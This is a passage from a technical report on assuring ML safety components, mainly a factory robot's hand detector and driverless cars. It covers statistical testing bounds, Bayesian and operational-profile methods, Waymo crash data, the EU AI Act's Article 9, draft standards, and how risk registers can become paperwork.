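To show that the hand detector on the Bolzano robot misses at most one hand in 10,000, the team therefore needs about 30,000 approaches without a miss. If the plan allows for one miss, the condition becomes

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

This gives *np* ≈ 4.74, or about 47,000 approaches. The team has to choose between these plans before testing starts. If it plans for 30,000 and extends the test to 47,000 only after a miss, a detector exactly at the limit will pass almost 8% of the time instead of 5%.

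*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95% confidence" in a bound on the failure rate means that, if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

The same rule applies to hours and miles. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the target for dangerous hardware failures at level D, takes about 300 million hours without a failure. A thousand cars driving day and night would need 34 years. For deaths, Zhao and colleagues use a RAND study for comparison. Human drivers in the US had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, so an automated car would have to drive 275 million miles without one to show that it is no worse.

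Showing that a system is unsafe takes far less testing than showing that it is safe. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. A few thousand miles of testing are enough to establish a crash rate this high.

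### What breaks the calculation

The trials have to be a random sample of real use, but test data rarely are. Tests aimed at likely weaknesses, such as those in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* or a search-based simulation, tend to overstate the failure rate, while leaving out hard cases understates it. Suppose one approach in 1,000 involves a wet glove, the network misses every wet glove, and the test data contain none. The team could record 30,000 successes and claim a bound of 1 in 10,000 when the true rate is 1 in 1,000.

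Errors also have to be independent. Suppose the 30,000 trials are 100 images from each of 300 approaches. If the network detects the hand in either all 100 images of an approach or none of them, the team effectively has 300 trials, and the bound is 1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for such clustering by adding a second unknown, the probability that one failure follows another.

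Dependence between trials can even make a longer failure-free record less convincing. Salako and Muhammad calculated how confident an assessor can be after a run of successes when the assessor is not quite sure that the trials are independent. As the run grows, confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run without failures could mean that the software is good or that easy conditions lasted a long time.

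Both conditions and software change after testing. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), miles support a reliability claim only for the software version that drove them, and each new version needs some road testing of its own. A developer who releases an update every month may never collect enough miles on any version to support such a claim.

Developers can run many more trials in simulation than in the real world. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the US, had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020. But these trials bound the failure rate only in the simulator. If real water on a lens causes one failure in 10,000 and the simulator has no water, no number of simulated runs will reveal the problem. More trials of the same kind solve none of these problems, so researchers have tried adding other information.

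### Weighting errors by how often they matter

The *operational profile* is the distribution of inputs that a system receives in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use it to estimate the probability λ that a network misclassifies its next input:

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

Here the possible inputs fall into small cells, Opᵢ is the probability that an input lands in cell *i*, and λᵢ is the error rate within that cell. The method has four steps:

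1. Divide the inputs into cells so small that everything in a cell should have the same label.
2. Estimate from operational data how often inputs fall into each cell.
3. Generate inputs within each cell and count how many the network gets wrong.
4. Multiply, add up, and carry the uncertainty of each estimate through to the total.

This gets more out of each labelled example than an ordinary test does, because the engineers also examine slightly altered versions of it.

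Dong and colleagues tried the method on three artificial datasets, in which each input is a point in a square.

| Dataset | Error on test data | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.0% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

The estimate is lower than the measured error every time, which should worry an assessor. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the robustness of these networks. The method probably also contributes, because it takes the network's own majority answer as correct in the many cells that contain no labelled example. If the network is wrong throughout such a cell, it gets a perfect score there. This would matter most when data are sparse, and the sparse dataset has the largest gap, almost tenfold.

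The published upper bounds are also puzzling. For the main example, the paper reports a bound of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate, but its formula gives 0.88% when applied to the reported variance. The published bound is correct only if the column labelled as variance contains standard deviations.

Images have too many pixels to divide into cells this way, so for two vehicles Dong and colleagues compressed the images into a few numbers and sampled a limited set of cells. The first was a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment. They traced how a misclassification could bring the vehicle too close to the equipment. They wanted to set the acceptable rate by comparison with human divers, but historical data on divers might not exist. Training the network on deliberately altered images reduced the estimated error rate.

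The second vehicle was a real ground robot that recognises five traffic signs. The same kind of training made its network more robust, but average precision fell from 0.98 to about 0.81, and overall reliability may have got worse. An ordinary accuracy test would have shown the drop in precision but not the gain in robustness, so combining the two measures is useful.

In both studies, the estimates stabilized as the number of sampled cells grew, but a stable estimate can still be wrong. The method rests on seven stated assumptions, including that the data represent real use and that the estimates for different cells are independent. Dong and colleagues doubt that any model with weaker assumptions is equally rigorous. A safety case that uses the method has to justify each assumption separately.

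### Starting from what engineers already believe

Bayesian inference combines test results with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what somebody believed before the test. When the tests produce few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete one. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a partial belief. It considers every prior consistent with that belief and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

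In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the assessor is 90% confident that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. Call this confidence θ and the corresponding death rate ε (1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile). The claim to establish is much weaker, namely that the rate is no higher than the human rate *p*. After *n* miles without a death, the least favourable distribution contains only two possibilities: the rate is ε, or it is just above *p*. Confidence in the claim is then

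θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

An assessor who is 90% confident before testing starts at odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. That takes 69 million miles, compared with 275 million under the ordinary rule, which uses no prior. An assessor who starts at 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9 and needs a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. One who starts at 50% needs about 273 million miles, almost the same as under the ordinary rule.

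The initial belief is therefore worth about 200 million miles, and someone has to justify it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety subsystem without ML, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by established methods. A new neural network lacks the decades of such evidence that exist for I-beams and brakes. Conventional safety engineering thus has a clear role in a risk-driven argument, since good design and verification supply the prior that tests then update.

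With this method, no amount of testing can support a claim stricter than ε if the only initial belief concerns ε.

A single failure greatly increases the mileage needed to support a claim. After one death, the assessor in this example needs 3.88 billion miles to claim a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, while a Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand needs 1.15 billion. The conservative assessor needs more because they have to consider that a very safe car would almost never kill anyone, which makes one death strong evidence that this car is not safe.

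Software updates can require just as much driving. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse. The new version then needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did, because the assessor no longer has direct evidence for the design, only a comparison with the old version. Waymo was driving about 50 million miles a quarter in spring 2026. At that rate, 19 million miles would take five weeks and 170 million about ten months.

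Less demanding claims need much less testing. If a farm or factory vehicle is allowed one failure per 1,000 miles, an assessor who is already 90% confident that its failure rate is ten times lower than that needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles to support the claim.

Even a conservative method gives over-optimistic answers if the data lack detail. Salako and Muhammad compared coarse logs, which record only that a safety monitor failed, with detailed logs, which also record whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. If the monitor hasn't failed, the extra detail makes no difference. After one failure, an assessor with the detailed log may need about 1,000 times as many further successes to regain confidence as one with the coarse log, and under weaker initial beliefs no number is enough. A team with the coarse log would regain its confidence too soon. Their targets are illustrative,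 but the robot's team can easily avoid this problem by keeping separate records of missed hands and false alarms from the first day.

### Predicting changes and watching for them

A causal model of the environment represents what causes what, so engineers can use it to predict the effect of a change they have not tested. Suppose the night shift runs the robot fast in dim light and the day shift runs it slowly in bright light. The network misses 20% of hands in dim light and 0.1% in bright light, whatever the speed. The factory's records therefore show a 20% miss rate when the robot runs fast and a 0.1% rate when it runs slowly. A causal model in which light, not speed, causes the misses predicts that slowing the arm in dim light would leave the rate at 20%. A team that relied on the correlation might slow the arm at night and expect the rate to fall to 0.1%.

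Such a model can also update the risk when a lamp fails, without a new test campaign. But the team has to identify the causes correctly, and it cannot separate the effect of light from that of speed using records from these two shifts. To do that, it would have to run the arm slowly in dim light, either in a simulator or with nobody nearby. If the model leaves out a cause, such as a new type of glove, its prediction will be wrong without any warning.

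Monitoring in use can reveal such mistakes. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues report a discussion of "bootstrapping", which some companies use. The company drives a number of miles with a safety driver and no crash, then continues without the driver, extrapolating from the earlier miles. A crash-free record alone supports very little extrapolation. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, then after *n* successful trials the chance that the next *m* also succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). Counting each mile as a trial, after a million crash-free miles the chance that the next million are also crash-free is only about one half.

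Participants in the discussion also worried that a company might explain away a crash as a freak event or as something the next software version has already fixed. They proposed starting from a strong safety case as the prior and updating it with data from deployed vehicles. The updates can apply to individual parts of the argument as well as to the whole, which is a major advantage because component failures are much more common than injuries.

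Suppose the robot has a light curtain as a second safeguard, and its safety case includes the claim that the network misses at most one hand in 10,000. With 1,000 approaches a day, the team should expect at most about ten misses in 100 days. If the curtain has to stop the robot for 25 missed hands in that time, the claim is almost certainly wrong, and the team knows this before anyone gets hurt.

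Counting false alarms is harder because a protective stop changes what happens next, so a safe outcome doesn't prove the stop was necessary. Salako and Muhammad recommend using the data recorded just before the stop to reconstruct what would have happened without it, although the answer then depends on a simulation.

### Doubt about the argument itself

*Assurance uncertainty* is doubt about whether an argument and its evidence support the claim. The test data may not represent real use, the simulator may lack an important condition, or the calculation may contain a mistake. A confidence interval for the failure rate does not account for these problems, because it assumes the statistical model is correct.

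This doubt can easily dominate the risk. Suppose an argument concludes that a system fails once in 100 million hours, but there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, in which case the true rate is one in 10,000. The average failure rate is

0.99 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁶

Once a possible flaw in the safety case is counted, the risk is about 100 times the stated rate. Cutting the stated rate to a tenth would hardly change this risk, whereas halving the chance of a flaw would halve it. Estimating confidence in the argument therefore helps a team decide where to put its effort. A team in this position should pay an outsider to look for mistakes in the safety case before it spends more on the network.

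Nobody can measure that 1%, so the calculation is better for comparing doubts than for certifying a system. In Assurance 2.0, an approach by Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers consider defeaters, which are specific reasons why an argument might fail. A team can investigate a defeater such as "the test data contain no wet gloves".

Small doubts also add up. If an argument depends on ten claims and the team is 99% confident in each, its confidence that all ten hold could be as low as 90%. According to Troubitsyna and colleagues, how to combine confidence across a whole safety case is still an open problem.

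Conventional safety engineering has the same problem, though less visibly, because it relies on rigorous methods to provide the confidence that the 4+1 principles require. Engineers understand how faults arise in ordinary hardware and software, and what to check. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that no comparable theory exists for learned models, and that engineers currently rely on test evidence alone to argue that an ML component is safe. If nobody knows how much a rigorous process reduces a network's failure rate, engineers still need to estimate that rate, even for a network labeled level D.

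### Field data from driverless cars

Deployed cars now provide enough data to estimate some of these rates directly. Waymo's *Safety Impact* compares crash rates over 220.6 million miles without a human driver, up to March 2026, with human crash rates in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages, and the intervals use the exact Poisson method, as Waymo's do.

| Crashes with | Expected at human rate | Waymo | Waymo per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate per million miles |
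|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 50 | 3 | 0.014 (0.003–0.040) | 0.23 |
| Any injury | 863 | 156 | 0.71 (0.60–0.83) | 3.91 |
| An injured pedestrian | 81 | 6 | 0.027 (0.010–0.059) | 0.37 |

Even the upper ends of these intervals are far below the human rates. The improvement includes pedestrians, so the lower total does not mask greater harm to them. In a September 2026 update covering more than 270 million miles, Waymo reported 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

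The company compiled these figures itself, but from crash reports it must file with the US regulator, and it publishes the report numbers so others can repeat the analysis. The human rate for injuries includes a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without it, Waymo's rate would still be about 73% lower. The comparison adjusts for where the cars drive but not for the time of day.

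New safety equipment explains little of the difference in claims between Waymo and the human average, although that average includes many old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that also compared Waymo with people driving the latest generation of cars. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for bodily injury than those drivers.

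The evidence is much weaker when it is split by city. Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries in Austin, which its chart shows as a 100% reduction. But it drove only 15.8 million miles there, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.19 per million miles, slightly above the human rate of 0.17. Austin's record alone therefore does not show that the cars are safer than human drivers there.

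Deaths are also too rare to show whether the cars are as safe as human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have about three fatal events in 270 million miles. Even with no deaths, the cars' record would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed to show that they are no worse than that average, and the total combines miles driven with many software versions.

The overall estimate has been stable through new cities and updates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison, at 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo's injury-crash rate was 80% lower than the human rate, close to the latest figure. A bad version could still go unnoticed in this average, because an update that doubled the injury rate for five million miles would add only three or four crashes to the 156.

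These data became available only after the cars were on the road, so they could not support the original decision to release the cars. A small operator may never get such data. To show that the sorting robot causes at most one injury per million hours, a factory would need three million hours without an injury, or 750 years for one robot working 4,000 hours a year.

The factory can instead break the claim into rates it can test. Suppose people reach towards the arm 100 times an hour, so the safeguards may fail together in at most one of 100 million approaches. If the network and the light curtain each fail in at most one of 10,000, and their failures are independent, the robot meets the target. Each rate takes about 30,000 trials to establish. But if the curtain also fails in 1% of the cases where the network does, the combined rate is 100 times too high. 30,000 ordinary trials would produce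 too few network failures to reveal this dependence. The team can measure the two rates, but to show that the failures are independent, it has to rely mainly on an engineering argument that the curtain and the camera have no common cause of failure.

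## What the law requires and what engineering teams do

Estimates of this kind will soon have legal consequences in the European Union. Its AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, to run a risk management process. The Act treats two main groups of systems as high-risk: stand-alone systems for sensitive uses such as biometrics, education and employment, and AI that is a safety component in a regulated product or is itself such a product.

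The camera above the sorting robot could supply images to both kinds of high-risk system. The hand detector is a safety component. If the factory also bought software that used the same images to score how fast each operator works, that software would be a stand-alone high-risk system, because the Act's list of sensitive uses includes monitoring workers' performance.

### Article 9 as an engineering process

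Article 9 of the Act describes the process. The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026. The provider has to document the process, keep it running for the system's whole life and review it regularly. Each cycle has four steps, which for the scoring software might look like this:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended. The software might score left-handed operators too low because the training videos showed few of them, and one of them might lose their job.
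2. Estimate and evaluate the risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A manager who bought the scores to plan training might use them to cut pay.
3. Evaluate any other risks that show up in data from real use, such as low scores for everyone on the night shift.
4. Adopt measures against the risks.

The fourth step refers only to risks identified in the first, so on its own it would not require measures against misuse or problems that appear after release. A later paragraph largely covers these cases by requiring the provider to eliminate or reduce all the risks identified and evaluated in these steps through design, as far as technically feasible.

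Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information. A system-theoretic analysis is much broader. For example, the rule that nobody may raise the belt speed until an engineer has recalculated the protective distance applies to the factory, so the provider could only recommend it or build a speed limit into the controller.

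The measures follow almost the same order as in ISO 12100: design first, then safeguards, then information and, where appropriate, training. The provider also has to consider how the measures affect each other. Collecting more video of left-handed operators would make the scores fairer, for example, but it would also mean filming them more.

After these measures, the residual risk from each hazard must be acceptable, and so must the overall residual risk. The second condition matters when there are many small risks. If a system has 40 independent hazards, each with a one in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 4%.

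Article 9 does not define "acceptable" but leaves the judgement to the provider. For employment software, no outside body has to check that judgement before sale. Legal scholars disagree about whether a provider may reject a measure because it costs too much. The Commission's original 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. The final wording, "technically feasible", seems to exclude cost, but "acceptable" and "appropriate" could allow it to be considered. ALARP is clearer because it states how much weight cost may have.

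The provider must test the system before it goes on the market, and during development as appropriate, "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Such thresholds allow a learned component to make some errors, but the provider must decide how many are tolerable before seeing the results. SMIRK's test report allowed more failures than its written requirement did, which shows why deciding beforehand matters.

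Article 9 sets no minimum amount of testing. Suppose a provider allows one wrong score in 1,000 and finds none in 200 tests. The provider could report that the system met the threshold, but by the rule of three the true error rate could be as high as 1.5%, or 15 times the threshold.

Providers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. A provider that already runs a risk management process under another EU law may combine it with this one, so a medical device manufacturer, for example, should not have to keep two sets of records about the same hazard.

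### The new dates

Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed them. Under the current amended text in the Official Journal, Article 9 applies to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

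The preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment as reasons for the change. The Commission had proposed making the start date depend on whether the standards were ready. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), Parliament and the Council rejected this and chose fixed dates. Companies may therefore have to comply even if the standards are late again.

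A system already on the market before the rules start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. Cuatrecasas explains that once one unit is lawfully on the market, the company can keep selling the same model under the exemption. If retraining an ML system counts as a significant change, a company has a reason not to fix a known weakness. If it doesn't, a system could change a great deal without ever coming under Article 9.

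*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so it is unclear whether it covers an AI agent test that goes wrong.

### A standard that requires a limit but names none

A provider can show compliance with Article 9 by following a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the standard is cited in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (iTeh Standards, *AI Risk Management*, catalogue entry).

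The draft standard for Article 9 is prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (2026), which CEN and CENELEC published in May 2026. It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm and excludes risks to the organisation itself. It therefore uses the narrower of the two meanings of "risk", at least for this purpose. Damage to property or the environment counts only if it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

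The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify an acceptable level. Management is responsible for a policy on how to set the criteria. The draft has one process for the criteria on individual residual risks and another for the overall residual risk. The rest resembles the ISO 12100 loop with more record-keeping. The team identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, tests the system, applies risk controls in order of preference, and collects information after release. Separate annexes deal with interference with fundamental rights and with the evidence behind the criteria.

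A single limit on errors would be hard to justify, because the same standard has to cover software that marks exams and software that identifies faces. But without one, two competitors could set very different limits. For example, one might allow 1 wrong score in 1,000 while the other allows 1 in 50. Both limits are objective, in that anyone can check whether the software meets them, but the second is far too lax if a wrong score can cost someone their job.

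The draft mainly protects against this by requiring providers to take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account. Once one company achieves one in 1,000, its competitor will find one in 50 harder to defend. This requirement works less well for a new kind of product, where nobody has yet shown what is achievable.

CEN submitted the draft to enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies collect comments, on 7 May 2026. The comment period ran until 9 July in Finland (SFS, 2026) and from 11 September to 11 November in Germany (DIN, 2026). The forecast publication date in the catalogue is 30 March 2027, about eight months before Article 9 starts to apply to stand-alone systems. The companion standard on quality management, EN 18286, has already been published, according to a list on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

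CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional rule for AI standards to save time. If an enquiry is positive, they can skip the usual formal vote and leave comments for the next version. Under that rule, a comment that prEN 18228 needs actual limits could not change the first edition.

The process has drawn criticism for its lack of openness. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called on the Commission to make the process more transparent. Openness matters more here than for a standard on screw threads, because this standard will shape how companies decide what risks to impose on other people.

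### One robot cell under two laws

The 2026 amendments also left only a few articles of the AI Act applying directly to AI in machinery, mainly the rule on which systems are high-risk and a provision on testing in real conditions. Without this change, a manufacturer would have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation, which already covers the safety of the whole machine.

The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, including Article 9. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so a robot with a learned hand detector could go on sale up to a year and a half before the new requirements take effect.

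The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. AI used solely for efficiency, convenience or quality control does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For the robot cell, this probably leads to the following results:

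| Software | Safety component? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Network that detects hands | Yes | Its purpose is to prevent injuries |
| Network that recognises objects by shape and colour | Usually not | It serves the sorting, unless an error could send the arm towards a person |
| Program that learns the most productive belt speed | Unclear | It serves efficiency, but a wrong speed can endanger the operator |
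| Software that scores operators | No, but high-risk under the AI Act | It monitors workers |

The belt program is the difficult case because a faster belt can make the robot dangerous without any failure. If the program set the speed too high because it had no information about the protective zone, its manufacturer could argue that it had worked as designed, and so had not failed or malfunctioned. The manufacturer would still have to deal with the hazard under general machinery law, but perhaps not under the stricter rules for AI.

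Even as a safety component, the hand detector is high-risk only if the product law requires an independent body to assess it. The Machinery Regulation requires this for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A network that keeps learning in the factory clearly fits that description, but it is less clear whether one that stays fixed after training does.

### What teams test

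A legal duty to manage risk doesn't guarantee safer systems. Article 9 depends on requirements precise enough to test, but existing research offers limited help with writing them. The 2024 review by Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues found that most of the research concerns the earlier steps of eliciting and analysing requirements.

A small survey gives some idea of what developers pay attention to. In *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) started with 163 quality attributes from standards and earlier studies. They removed duplicates and attributes that developers can't test on the component alone, which left 30 in seven categories. In August and September 2025, they surveyed invited practitioners from a government technology centre, a software research institute and a large industrial organisation, and received 22 complete responses.

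They first asked which properties the participants "do (or should)" usually test. About 19% of the 128 answers concerned accuracy and related measures. Inference quality, latency and bias followed with about 6% each, and most other properties came up only once or twice. Because the question covered both what people test and what they think they should test, actual testing may be even narrower.

The participants then rated the 30 attributes. Reliability, testability and functional correctness were among the five they considered most important. Ratings were most mixed for the category that includes fairness, economic risk, and risk to health and safety. More participants called its attributes unimportant to test than those of any other category.

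Lewis and colleagues suggest that developers may see little benefit in such difficult tests, or assume that somebody deals with these risks elsewhere, for example during data collection. A low rating can also be reasonable, since someone whose model sorts invoices has little reason to test for injuries. The published ratings do not separate such people from those who build robots. The survey had 22 invited participants, so it can't show how common these views are.

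The definition of the safety attribute may be a bigger problem than its rating. The definition covers risks to the health and safety of "system users". A pedestrian hit by a car is not a user of that car, so a team could test this attribute thoroughly without considering pedestrians.

The assumption that somebody else will handle safety fits the way many companies organise the work. Lewis and colleagues note that model developers are often outside the product team, or work for another firm, and never see the requirements of the whole system. According to the National Academies' 2025 report, ML researchers want a model that works everywhere, while safety engineers restrict where it operates. If the researchers train the hand detector and the engineers write the safety case, it can easily happen that nobody works out how many hands the detector is allowed to miss.

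### A trial in a working team

*Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Romao, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) describes RefineML, an approach meant to bring these groups together. It starts with a workshop in which the whole team goes through 60 common concerns about goals, users, infrastructure, models and data. The team then checks whether the data and the model are feasible. It also builds a stand-in for the model that returns outputs of the right form, so programmers can start work before the real model exists. The team improves the model in named levels, each with its own acceptance criteria.

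A Brazilian university laboratory used RefineML from June to November 2025 to build fraud protection for the cybersecurity company EXA. The team delivered models that detect scam messages, check web addresses and extract text from screenshots, all of which went into production. The evaluation consisted of questionnaires from the ten team members and interviews with the project lead and EXA's business owner.

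Most of the answers were positive. The people who found the approach hardest to learn and apply were mainly two junior developers. The business owner called the difficulty of predicting how long ML work will take "the only pain" that no approach had solved.

Some comments suggest that the process changed what the team built. One data scientist said that reviewing the users' concerns showed that response time mattered as much as accuracy, which limited the choice of model from the start. Others said the feasibility checks exposed biases that could have ruined the project and a need for more labelled data.

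All of this is evidence that a team can use RefineML and thinks it helps. The first version of the scam detector outperformed EXA's existing solution, but a new model can beat an old one for many reasons, and we can't tell how much RefineML contributed because no second team built the same product without it. The paper's first author also helped run the process, so the team may have had better support than most companies could provide. The goal was to manage the project well, which is related to reducing harm but not the same.

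### Usable methods and safer systems

The survey has the same limitation. All 22 participants agreed, 15 of them strongly, that considering quality attributes reveals more problems before release, but nobody counted the problems. The practitioners who commented on STPA in 2022 likewise gave first impressions of the method and did not test whether it prevents accidents.

Researchers can test an individual technique by comparing a network trained with it to one trained without it. Choosing training data by risk, for example, reduced near-collisions between simulated aircraft. A company's whole process is much harder to test this way, so the evidence for it is weaker. Waymo's record shows far fewer injuries than human drivers cause, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from its risk assessments rather than from better sensors, cautious driving or billions of simulated miles.

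A trial that measured harm directly would have to be very large. Suppose 2% of comparable systems seriously injure somebody in a year, and a good process halves that. Researchers would need about 2,300 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. More realistically, they could give 20 teams the same robot design with ten hidden hazards, have half the teams follow the process, and count how many hazards each team removes. This would measure what teams change rather than injuries, but it would be more informative than asking them whether they liked the method.

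Accident investigations provide another kind of evidence. In March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because the software's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The Board listed inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

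A basic hazard analysis would probably have included people who cross the road in the wrong place, so this is fairly good evidence that the lack of one mattered. It is weaker evidence that a thorough process helps in general, because investigators study systems that failed, and not the companies that skipped the analysis and had no accident or those where the analysis prevented a death.

### When the risk register becomes paperwork

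A risk register lists risks with their estimated likelihood and severity, the planned measures and the people responsible. Critics say that teams fill in such lists to satisfy an assessor and then build what they would have built anyway. RefineML's users similarly warned that the initial specification could become a "dead document", useful for introducing new colleagues to the project but rarely consulted during the work.

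A fatal accident unrelated to ML shows how badly a safety case can fail. In September 2006, the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2002 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. The contractor had left more than 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

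The critics are right that a safety document can exist without making anything safer. But Haddon-Cave also concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He recommended making safety cases shorter and more focused on the main hazards, not abolishing them.

Article 9 could easily lead to more risk registers that don't reflect careful work. Providers have to document their process, in many cases nobody outside the company checks the result before sale, and a language model can now write a plausible register in minutes. A long register is therefore even weaker evidence of careful work than it used to be.

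Risk-driven assurance partly helps, because a risk that an engineer has linked to the belt speed and a set of tests is harder to forget than a line in a spreadsheet. It would not have helped much with the Nimrod, where people did not believe there was anything to find.

An assessor can check whether a risk register is only paperwork with fairly little effort, by picking a few serious risks from it and asking what the team did differently because of each one. The answer might be a changed design, a new test, a narrower operational design domain or a decision not to build something. SMIRK would pass this check for ghost braking, because the team added the anomaly detector to prevent it. The assessor should then ask how the change affected the other risks, and in SMIRK's case would find the road worker in the test records.
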